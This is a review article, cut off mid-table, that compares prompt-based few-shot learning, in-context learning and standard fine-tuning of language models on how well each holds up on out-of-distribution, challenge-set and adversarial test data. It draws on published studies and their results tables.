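# Prompt-based few-shot learning and standard fine-tuning: which holds up better on out-of-distribution data

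## Background: ways to adapt a language model, kinds of test data, and measures of robustness

Prompt-based few-shot learning and standard fine-tuning are two ways of adapting a pretrained language model to a particular task. A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. To get it to label film reviews or answer questions about a passage, a developer usually adapts it with labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers.

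Labelled examples come from a particular source, such as one website or one group of paid annotators. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Models usually score lower on OOD data. One cause is that they rely on shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label in the adaptation data but not in general. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of the word "not", which often appears in training pairs whose sentences contradict each other. A model may therefore learn to label any pair containing "not" a contradiction.

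In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) expected prompting to suffer less from this problem. They argued that a model has more potential to exploit spurious correlations when it is more expressive and its training data is narrower, and fine-tuning trains a large model on narrow data. A handful of examples in a prompt gives the model less opportunity to learn an overly narrow distribution. However, they did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their paper does not directly test the idea on a single model.

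### Four ways to adapt a model

Take the review "No reason to watch it." and the task of labelling it positive or negative.

In standard fine-tuning, the developer adds a newly initialised output layer, or head, to the pretrained model. The input is the bare review with a special marker in front. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which in the widely used model RoBERTa-large has 1,024 numbers. The head multiplies the vector at the front marker by a grid of weights W, with one row for each label, and converts the two resulting scores into probabilities:

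p(label | review) = softmax(W · h_front)

The head has two rows of 1,024 new weights, or 2,048 in total. They all start at random values, so the head's output is meaningless before training. Training adjusts the head and all the pretrained weights together to raise the probability of the correct labels. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that so many random weights are hard to learn from 32 examples.

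Prompt-based fine-tuning needs no head. The developer wraps the review in a template, so that the input becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___." Filling blanks is what models like RoBERTa did throughout pretraining, and the pretrained output layer already gives a score to every word in the vocabulary. A verbalizer says which word stands for which label, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, define the two formally. A template (their word is "pattern") is a function that turns an input into text with exactly one blank, and a verbalizer is a function that gives each label its own word. The probability of a label compares the scores of the label words at the blank:

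p(positive | review) = exp(s_great) / (exp(s_great) + exp(s_terrible))

If "great" scores 1 and "terrible" scores 3, the model assigns a 12% probability to the review being positive and 88% to it being negative. Training on labelled reviews changes the pretrained weights so that the right word scores higher, without adding any new weights.

Accuracy depends on which words stand for the labels and where the blank is placed. With 16 training examples per label on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, Gao and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 92.7% for great/terrible and 91.5% for the meaningless pair cat/dog. Reversing the first pair, so that "terrible" stood for positive, gave 83.2%, still slightly above the 81.4% of standard fine-tuning. To score that well with reversed words, a model must have learned to override their ordinary meaning during training. On a sentence-pair task,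 moving the blank from between the sentences to the end lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 65.8%.

Some published methods combine these techniques. Schick and Schütze's full procedure, Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), fine-tunes a separate model for each of several templates and uses the models together to label a large amount of unlabelled text. It then trains a classifier with an ordinary head on that newly labelled text, so the final model uses no prompt. Gao and colleagues add solved examples to the prompt while still training the weights.

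In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The developer writes a few labelled reviews into the input, followed by the new one: "A joy from start to finish. It was great. Two hours I will never get back. It was terrible. No reason to watch it. It was". The answer is the word the model predicts next. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as learning that occurs during inference, while the model is in use. *The Prompt Report* (2024) notes that practitioners often apply the term "in-context learning" where a model appears to learn a new task from its prompt, whereas Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether it learns the task or recognises a pattern from pretraining.

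Zero-shot prompting also omits the examples. The input is the review in its template, or the review with an instruction such as "Say whether this review is positive or negative". The model has no adaptation data from which to learn a shortcut, but it can still use one learned in pretraining. The Gradient's *Prompting*, an overview of the field, mentions a case in which GPT-3 received "N/A" in place of a review and leaned towards "positive".

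| Procedure | Input | Weights that change | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | The review alone | All pretrained weights and a new head | The new head |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | The review in a template | All pretrained weights | The pretrained output layer, at the blank |
| In-context learning | Labelled reviews, then the new review | None | The pretrained output layer, as the next word |
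| Zero-shot prompting | The review with a template or instruction | None | The pretrained output layer, as the blank or next word |

The phrase "prompt-based few-shot learning" covers both in-context learning and prompt-based fine-tuning with few examples, which causes much confusion. Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" for learning in which no weights change. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) uses the longer phrase for methods that train the weights. A finding about one procedure may not hold for the other, since only prompt-based fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

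The same division exists in question answering. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) describes standard fine-tuning as adding a head that predicts which span of the passage contains the answer. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the model generates the answer as text, using its existing output layer.

The number of examples is a separate choice from the procedure. To fine-tune a model with a head, a developer can use 32 examples or the 392,702 in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A study that compares few-shot prompting with standard fine-tuning on a full dataset therefore changes both the procedure and the number of examples.

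### Three kinds of test data

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides OOD tests into three kinds: natural distribution shifts, challenge sets and adversarial examples. To test a natural shift, researchers only need to know of another source of text. To build a challenge set, they usually start from a known shortcut, and to build an adversarial example, they need access to a model.

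A natural distribution shift is a change in the source of the data that nobody designed to make a model fail. A well-controlled example in language builds on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, for which people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated this process on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, keeping the task and the instructions to the question writers nearly the same. A Wikipedia question might ask when two countries signed a treaty, while an Amazon question might ask how long a reviewer's kettle took to boil.

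They then tested more than 100 existing SQuAD models, scoring them by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On average the models lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers themselves served as the human comparison group and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Harder questions can therefore account for only a small part of the models' loss.

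Most natural shifts are less controlled. Awadalla and colleagues used these four test sets along with eleven others, including school textbook questions and medical articles. These others can differ from SQuAD in how people wrote the questions as well as in the text. Miller and colleagues warn that even human scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a news dataset, so a drop in a model's score between two such datasets reflects both the model's fragility and a difference in difficulty.

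A challenge set consists of examples on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers, and its makers do not consult the model under test. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer", although the two sentences contain the same words. McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three shortcuts:

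- Lexical overlap: a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. The lawyer and the actor show where this fails.
- Subsequence: a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

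For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence patterns and generated 1,000 pairs from each, for a total of 30,000 pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of them. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut will score close to 100% on one half and close to 0% on the other. Its overall score of about 50% will look like guessing, so the halves must be scored separately to reveal the shortcut. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, scored 0% on swaps of subject and object after standard fine-tuning on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, which may partly explain BERT's score.

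PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) applies a similar idea to judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) give the example pair "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They made some pairs with a program that swapped words within a sentence and kept the result if a language model scored it about as natural as the original. They made others by translating sentences into German and back, and most of these pairs do have the same meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

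PAWS has 108,463 pairs in total, but the most relevant part here is the one drawn from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of questions from the website Quora. Its development set has only 677 pairs, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. In the Quora part as a whole, 31.3% of pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%. BERT scored 33% after fine-tuning on QQP, as expected if it treated nearly every pair with the same words as a paraphrase. PAWS is a challenge set, despite the word "adversaries" in its name, because its makers did not search for the errors of any particular classifier.

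An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err while the correct label stays the same. Suppose a model labels "No reason to watch it." negative but labels "No cause to watch it." positive. A reader sees no difference in opinion, so the second version is an adversarial example. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state two conditions for a model F, an original text X and an altered text X′:

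F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here Sim measures how similar the texts are, and ε is the minimum similarity the attacker accepts. Their program, TextFooler, first deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 synonyms, discards those with the wrong part of speech and those that change the sentence too much, and queries the model with the rest. It repeats this with the next most important word until the prediction flips. Changing about one word in six cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

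TextFooler is an adaptive attack, because it runs a fresh search against each model. A static attack uses a fixed set of adversarial examples from an earlier search, usually against other models. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a static set called AdvGLUE from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. The tasks are sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP) and three forms of inference (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). They applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, typing errors, changes of syntax and distracting additions such as random web links.

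The automatic search used three stand-in models, all trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTas. An altered example was kept only if it fooled the model it was made for and the other two as well. Word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example, which was kept if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

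Filtering removed about 90% of the raw examples. Some 60 to 80% of the examples dropped out before any annotator read them, because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. This weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that the 90% loss is evidence that automatic attacks mostly produce invalid text. Still, a large share of the examples that annotators read were ambiguous or had changed in meaning, so a low score under an unfiltered attack may overstate how fragile a model is.

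The final AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 examples, not all of which are adversarial in the strict sense. By Wang and colleagues' counts, 1,760 (35%) are either examples with distracting text added or items from human-written test collections, and these did not go through the filtering. Some of the human-written items test negation or arithmetic and would fit in a challenge set. An AdvGLUE score therefore averages over different kinds of difficulty.

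### Four measures of robustness

The simplest measure is OOD accuracy, the percentage of OOD examples a model gets right. It answers the practical question of which model to use on the new data. But a model may do well on it merely because it is better at the task everywhere, so most studies also look at the loss relative to ID performance:

gap = ID − OOD

relative drop = (ID − OOD) / ID × 100

Studies of attacks use the adversarial score in place of the OOD score. Nookala and colleagues chose the relative drop because they wanted to know how reliably a model's ordinary score predicts its score under attack.

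The fourth measure, effective robustness, comes from research on images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy very closely for ordinary models. A model that improves on ID data usually improves on OOD data by a predictable amount. They proposed to call a model robust only if it beats that prediction:

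effective robustness = OOD score − β(ID score)

The function β gives the OOD score that the baseline trend predicts at a given ID score. To find it, Taori and colleagues took the models without any special robustness training and fitted a straight line on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(β(x)) = a + b · logit(x)

The logit scale stretches out the region near 100%, where each further point of accuracy is harder to gain, and the models lie closer to a straight line on this scale. Awadalla and colleagues extended the method to question answering. Because they used fully fine-tuned models as the baseline, standard fine-tuning on a full dataset has an effective robustness of about zero in their study, and the other procedures score above or below that.

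An invented example shows how much the choice of robustness measure matters. Model A labels 94% of film reviews and 84% of restaurant reviews correctly, while model B labels 70% and 61% correctly. Suppose the baseline trend is that the odds of a correct answer halve on restaurant reviews, which on the logit scale means b = 1 and a = −0.69. Model A's odds on film reviews are 94 to 6, or 15.7. Halving them gives 7.8, or an accuracy of 88.7%, so model A is 4.7 points below the trend. Model B's odds halve from 2.33 to 1.17, or an accuracy of 53.8%, so model B is 7.2 points above the trend.

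| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 84% | 61% | A |
| Gap | 10 points | 9 points | B |
| Relative drop | 10.6% | 12.9% | A |
| Effective robustness | −4.7 points | +7.2 points | B |

The ranking of the two models reverses from each row to the next. Few people would choose model B for restaurant reviews, and an even worse model would score better on some measures. A model that flips a coin scores 50% on both sources, so its gap and relative drop are zero. The trend predicts an OOD accuracy of 33.3% for it, so its effective robustness is +16.7 points. Taori and colleagues knew that a method can raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, and they recommended also checking that OOD accuracy rises.

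Zero-shot prompting uses no adaptation examples, so strictly speaking no test data are in-distribution (ID) for it. Researchers treat the dataset on which they trained the other models as its ID data. The gap between its ID and out-of-distribution performance then compares two datasets, neither of which was used to adapt the model, and partly reflects which one is easier.

### The competing findings

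Awadalla and colleagues found that in-context learning, zero-shot prompting and few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning are all more robust to natural shift than standard fine-tuning. Other researchers found that this advantage disappears when the two approaches are compared under equal conditions, such as the same model and number of examples. Others argue that prompt-based fine-tuning learns shortcuts even from few examples. Nookala and colleagues found that deliberate attacks cause a larger relative drop in performance for plain prompt-based fine-tuning than for standard fine-tuning, although using unlabelled data or several prompts reversed the result. Another study of attacks found prompting more robust.

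## The case that prompting is more robust to natural shift

The case for prompting builds on Brown and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning on narrow data leads a model to learn the quirks of its source. Suppose that in Wikipedia articles the answer to a "when" question is usually a four-digit year. A model trained on thousands of these questions can raise its score by picking out four-digit numbers. This shortcut could fail on a kettle review, where the only four-digit number may be part of the product name.

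A model with eight examples in its prompt, or none, has had little chance to learn this habit. It also keeps all its pretrained weights, which were learned from a far wider range of text. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) expect in-context learning to lose less on new data because the weights don't change. Awadalla and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can leave a model "overspecialized to the downstream task".

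Supporters of this claim accept that a fine-tuned model usually scores higher on data from the source it was trained on. They predict that if a prompted model and a fine-tuned model have the same in-distribution score, the prompted one will be more robust, meaning it will score higher on out-of-distribution data. They also expect robustness to fall as a model trains on more examples from one source.

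### Question answering with more than 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues ran the broadest test of these predictions so far. They evaluated more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights, including BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and OPT, an openly released counterpart to GPT-3. All the labelled examples came from the training set of SQuAD, the ID dataset, and every model then answered questions from SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Besides the datasets already described, these included English exams from China, CNN articles, film plots and clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

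They plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on the other 15 datasets. Almost every model scored lower on the other datasets. On the logit scale, the fully fine-tuned models lay close to a straight line, so a model's SQuAD score largely determined its OOD score. The pretrained model's design did not affect this line, and among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size did not correlate strongly with effective robustness.

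How the model was adapted did make a difference. Zero-shot prompting and in-context learning with one or four SQuAD examples produced models well above the line.

Awadalla and colleagues trained few-shot models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, doubling the number each time and using three random samples at each size. Models with a new span-prediction head stayed close to the line for full fine-tuning, while those trained with prompt-based fine-tuning rose above it. Training on few examples was therefore not enough to make a model robust. It also mattered that the model answered through its pretrained output layer, which does not follow from the simplest version of the argument.

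GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were the most robust models under few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning. As the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, their SQuAD scores increased and their effective robustness fell, as the argument predicts. Awadalla and colleagues infer that a model with good zero-shot ability generalises better after few-shot training. However, these two models were also larger than all the others in the few-shot experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that size or design could be the real cause.

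The evidence for prompt-based fine-tuning on a full dataset is less clear. In their detailed results, Awadalla and colleagues describe prompt-based fine-tuning in general as more robust than training with a head. But their list of exceptions to the common trend includes only the few-shot version.

Several other techniques gave no benefit. Adapters (small trainable layers inserted into a model), LoRA (a small trained correction to the existing weights), and prefix tuning (trained vectors that the model processes along with the input) all leave the pretrained weights unchanged, yet the resulting models were neither more nor less robust than fully fine-tuned ones. Preserving the pretrained weights is therefore not sufficient for robustness, and the explanation Si and colleagues offer is incomplete. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness by adding small disturbances,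 also left models on the common line.

The practical benefit of prompting in this study was small. The best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model had similar average scores on the 15 OOD datasets, but the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. A developer with the SQuAD training set would have had no accuracy reason to choose the prompted model. Prompting would have been useful to someone with only four labelled examples, who could have matched the best fine-tuned model on new sources.

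The in-context scores may also be too low. To save space, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens and each example passage to 100. If the answer came later in a test passage, the prompt did not include it.

The averages hide three exceptions among the individual datasets:

- On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* clues with text from Google searches, zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness, apart from the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B. The cut to 200 tokens may have contributed, since search results can be long. Few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning kept its advantage.
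- On the new Wikipedia questions that Miller and colleagues collected, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD. There was almost no loss for prompting to prevent.
- On DROP, which requires reasoning such as arithmetic over a passage, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. A single straight line therefore describes the fine-tuned models poorly on this dataset.

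Awadalla and colleagues name further limits. They used only SQuAD as the ID dataset, and its passages come from Wikipedia, so training on another source might give different results. They ran each fully fine-tuned model only once, although chance differences in starting weights and data order can affect scores. As a check, they trained RoBERTa-large six times and found that its average robustness varied little. They tested OPT-175B only once with each number of examples, whereas the other in-context results come from three random draws.

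### GPT-3 and smaller fine-tuned models

Si and colleagues compared in-context learning in GPT-3 with standard fine-tuning of much smaller models. They used code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 than the one Brown and colleagues described. They tested natural shift on MRQA, which has six question-answering datasets for training and six others for testing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the six training datasets and gave GPT-3 eight random examples from those datasets in its prompt.

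Fine-tuned RoBERTa's F1 fell 19.5 points, from 81.6 on the source datasets to 62.1 on the new ones, while GPT-3's fell 2.6 points, from 79.8 to 77.2. Unlike the best in-context model in the study by Awadalla and colleagues, GPT-3 was almost level with RoBERTa on ID data and far ahead on OOD data. Its lead was largest on school textbook questions (84.8 against 59.0) and medical questions (86.2 against 64.1). On questions generated from a knowledge base, it was only 2 points ahead.

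Si and colleagues also replaced the source examples in the prompt with examples from each test dataset. They report an average F1 of 77.2 in both cases, so it is unclear what the examples contribute. The individual scores they list for source examples average 77.9, which would reduce GPT-3's gap to 1.9 points. The choice of examples also made little difference when GPT-3 answered TriviaQA questions from memory. It got 73.8% right with examples from TriviaQA and 73.0% with examples from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches.

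Their other tests are part of the same case for prompting, though they do not measure natural shift. HANS and PAWS are the challenge sets described earlier, and AdvGLUE is the static set of adversarial examples. Contrast sets are test examples that experts have edited slightly to change the correct label. For all of these tests, GPT-3's prompt included examples from the ordinary training data, 16 of them for HANS, PAWS and AdvGLUE.

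| ID data → OOD data | RoBERTa, fine-tuned: ID | OOD | Gap | GPT-3, in-context: ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA sources → MRQA new datasets | 81.6 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 2.6 |
| MNLI → HANS | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP → PAWS | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| GLUE → AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 14.9 |
| BoolQ → BoolQ contrast set | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |

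GPT-3 had the smaller gap in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the two models started within a point of each other, so a lower starting score cannot explain GPT-3's smaller loss. On HANS, RoBERTa was more accurate than GPT-3 on both the ordinary data (MNLI) and the challenge set, and GPT-3's gap was smaller mainly because its MNLI score was so much lower.

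The HANS average also hides the kind of errors the challenge set was designed to find. GPT-3 handled lexical overlap well, scoring 96.9% on the pairs where that shortcut fails. For the constituent shortcut, it scored 87.2% where the shortcut gives the right answer and 42.2% where it fails. For the subsequence shortcut, the figures were 84.0% and 53.7%.

On PAWS, GPT-3's 73.7% is far above RoBERTa's 39.5%. However, a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%.

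The AdvGLUE comparison puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues mostly selected examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. Two other fine-tuned models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, had gaps of about 31 points, compared with RoBERTa's 40. GPT-3 still did better than both on average, but on QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, ALBERT scored 63.8% and GPT-3 57.4%.

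The study's greatest weakness is that the models it compares differ so much in size. The RoBERTa model in the MRQA comparison has 123 million weights, and the fine-tuned models in the HANS and PAWS comparisons have about 350 million. Si and colleagues give no size for code-davinci-002, but they list an earlier GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, at 175 billion, more than 1,400 times as many as the smaller RoBERTa. The models also differ in their pretraining text and design. The results therefore show that GPT-3 with a prompt was more robust than smaller fine-tuned models, but not that prompting was the reason.

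Two further results suggest that the model mattered a great deal. With the same number of prompt examples, text-davinci-001 fell 30 points, from 72.4% on QQP to 42.4% on PAWS, and the smaller text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion weights, fell from 40.1% to 32.1%, so in-context learning did not prevent a drop in either model. On MRQA, stronger fine-tuned models also reduced GPT-3's lead. T5, trained only on SQuAD, averaged 69.7 on the six new datasets, compared with RoBERTa's 62.1.

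T5 also provides a comparison within a single model. Prompt tuning trains a set of vectors that the model reads before the input, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. With prompt tuning, T5 scored almost the same on SQuAD as with ordinary fine-tuning (94.8 versus 94.9), but averaged 2 points higher on the new datasets, at 71.7. The whole improvement came from the textbook questions, since the averages on the other five datasets differ by 0.1 points.

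Si and colleagues say they do not know whether GPT-3's small gaps come from prompting, the pretraining data, the training objective, or the model's design. Liu and colleagues (2022), Mosbach and colleagues, and Lampinen and colleagues have since tried to make the comparison fairer.

### Current models

Both of these studies date from 2022, and their models are now several generations old. More recent prompted models often have little or no disadvantage even on ID data. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot prompting with fine-tuned models on 14 test sets of speeches, news and web pages. Among ten models, GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.3 and GPT-4o 2.4, ahead of the fine-tuned models at 3.2, even though the fine-tuned models were mostly tested on data similar to their training data. The fine-tuned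 models still beat most prompted models at identifying topics and genres, where the labels follow detailed guidelines.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues measured natural shift more directly in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (November 2026). They used ten datasets of social-media posts and comments in five languages. The task was to label each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned two small multilingual models, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each dataset separately and tested each resulting model on the other nine. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, received only instructions and descriptions of the four emotions.

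They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions. The F1 score for an emotion combines the share of texts with that emotion that the model identifies and the share of the model's guesses of that emotion that are right. The published version of XLM-EMO was trained on two of the ten datasets, so comparisons with it use the other eight.

| Model and adaptation | Macro-F1, ten datasets | Macro-F1, eight datasets |
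|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, zero-shot | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the test dataset's own training data | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| tabularisai, as published | 52.5 | 50.2 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the test dataset's own training data | – | 69.0 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | – | 59.6 |
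| XLM-EMO, as published | – | 61.6 |

Fine-tuned models lost 16 points (tabularisai) or 9.5 points (XLM-EMO) when the test data came from another dataset. GPT-6 Luna was only about 1 point behind models trained on the same dataset as the test data, and 8 to 15 points ahead of those trained on a different one. In 2022, the best in-context model started further behind, so its robustness only brought it level with the best fine-tuned model on new sources, whereas GPT-6 Luna started almost level and was more accurate on them.

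The results for XLM-EMO fit the argument about single sources especially well. Fine-tuning it on another emotion dataset made it 2 points worse than the published version. The same procedure improved tabularisai by almost 3 points. That model was originally trained on synthetic text, so real examples may have helped even though they came from the wrong source.

Again, prompting alone does not explain the advantage. Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with 2 billion weights, received the same instructions as GPT-6 Luna and scored 13.5 points lower. On the eight shared datasets, it did worse than XLM-EMO trained on the wrong source. Piccolo and colleagues also say they do not know what was in GPT-6 Luna's training data. Their statistical analysis suggests that GPT-6 Luna's advantage over tabularisai would extend to new emotion datasets, but does not support the same conclusion about its advantage over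 XLM-EMO.

Studies of hate speech, where datasets differ in both their text and their definitions of hate speech, show a similar pattern. *xList-Hate* (2026) compared models trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront with a language model prompted to work through a checklist. The trained models did better on Stormfront, but the checklist method tended to keep more of its score on other datasets. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) used a prompted language model to label text from a new dataset, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier improved substantially on that dataset without any human labels from it, so the prompted model must have supplied useful information that the classifier had not learned from its original training data.

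All these comparisons set a large prompted model against a smaller fine-tuned one. Results are more mixed when researchers prompt and fine-tune the same model. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, 2026) studied models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. They tested two sizes of Latxa, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Basque, with zero-shot prompting and after training all its weights on a large set of graded answers. The model wrote its grade as text, so the training was a full-data form of prompt-based fine-tuning.

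The ID test set, RECON, was made the same way as the training data, with a language model producing the answers and grades. In the OOD set, FLASK, people graded the answers. The figures below are correlations with the correct grades on the English versions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Test set | Zero-shot prompting | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa, 70 billion weights | RECON (ID) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
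| Latxa, 70 billion weights | FLASK (OOD) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Latxa, 8 billion weights | RECON (ID) | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Latxa, 8 billion weights | FLASK (OOD) | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Training improved the large model on in-distribution data and made it worse on out-of-distribution data, as the argument predicts. The same happened in Spanish and Basque. With each round of training, the model gave the top grade of 5 more often. In another table, Zubiaga and colleagues list a lower zero-shot FLASK score for the large model (0.52). Using that score would make the loss smaller but not reverse it.

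Training raised the small model's correlation on both test sets, although its average squared error on FLASK in English also grew. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that a small model does not know enough to do the task without training, while a large one has more knowledge to lose. On FLASK, however, the trained small model still performed much worse than the large model with zero-shot prompting.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports results for two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Its tests combine changes of subject with artificial changes, such as new classes, so they only partly concern natural shift. Fine-tuning on one set of data, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, raised the 0.6-billion-weight version's accuracy on shifted data from 57.5% to 64.2% and left the 4-billion-weight version's unchanged at about 80%. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*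 (2026), which uses artificial languages, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on ID data and about equally well on OOD data.

The number of training sources also matters. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a language model on many hate-speech datasets at once and tested it on one left out of training. The trained model generally did better on that dataset than zero-shot prompting with the same instructions. None of the few-shot prompts tested matched the zero-shot prompt. A shortcut that works on one dataset is less likely to work on all the others, so a model trained on many sources is less likely to learn it.

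## Whether the advantage survives equal conditions

Most of the evidence for prompting comes from comparing a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) criticise the study by Si and colleagues for this, and note that the number of labelled examples also differed. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* adds that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for only two to five passes through the training data, which may have been too few.

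This objection matters only if a model's size and pretraining affect its robustness. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT models with 2 to 24 layers and RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion tokens of text. They compared the models' OOD scores at equal ID scores. On average, larger models were more robust in sentiment analysis but not in natural language inference or question answering. More pretraining text helped in sentiment and inference but not in question answering, except on individual test sets such as medical questions.

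Awadalla and colleagues also found no strong effect of model size in question answering, so the objection is weaker for their results than for results on inference or sentiment. However, all the models in these size comparisons were far smaller than GPT-3, and an effect could appear at larger sizes.

The case for prompting also combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that changing a model's weights makes it less robust, which researchers can test by comparing in-context learning with prompt-based fine-tuning of the same model. The second is that the new output layer added in standard fine-tuning makes the model less robust, which they can test by comparing prompt-based fine-tuning with standard fine-tuning.

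### Changing the weights

Mosbach and colleagues tested the first claim on seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. They used 16 labelled examples for both methods and repeated each comparison with ten random samples. The OOD tests were challenge sets. They used the lexical-overlap part of HANS for models adapted on MNLI or RTE, two inference datasets, and the Quora part of PAWS for models adapted on QQP.

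Fine-tuning ran for 40 passes through the 16 examples. Accuracy can change a great deal during that time, so the researchers had to choose which saved version of the model, or checkpoint, to evaluate. One set of results uses the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, and another uses the one with the best OOD accuracy. The table shows fine-tuning's lead in percentage points when both methods used a model of the same size. A negative number means that in-context learning was ahead.

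| Weights | RTE itself | RTE → HANS | MNLI itself | MNLI → HANS | RTE → HANS, best OOD checkpoint | MNLI → HANS, best OOD checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +8 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| 2.7 billion | +8 | +3 | +8 | +1 | +11 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 | +15 | +12 |
| 13 billion | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 | +14 | +11 |
| 30 billion | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 | +6 | +10 |

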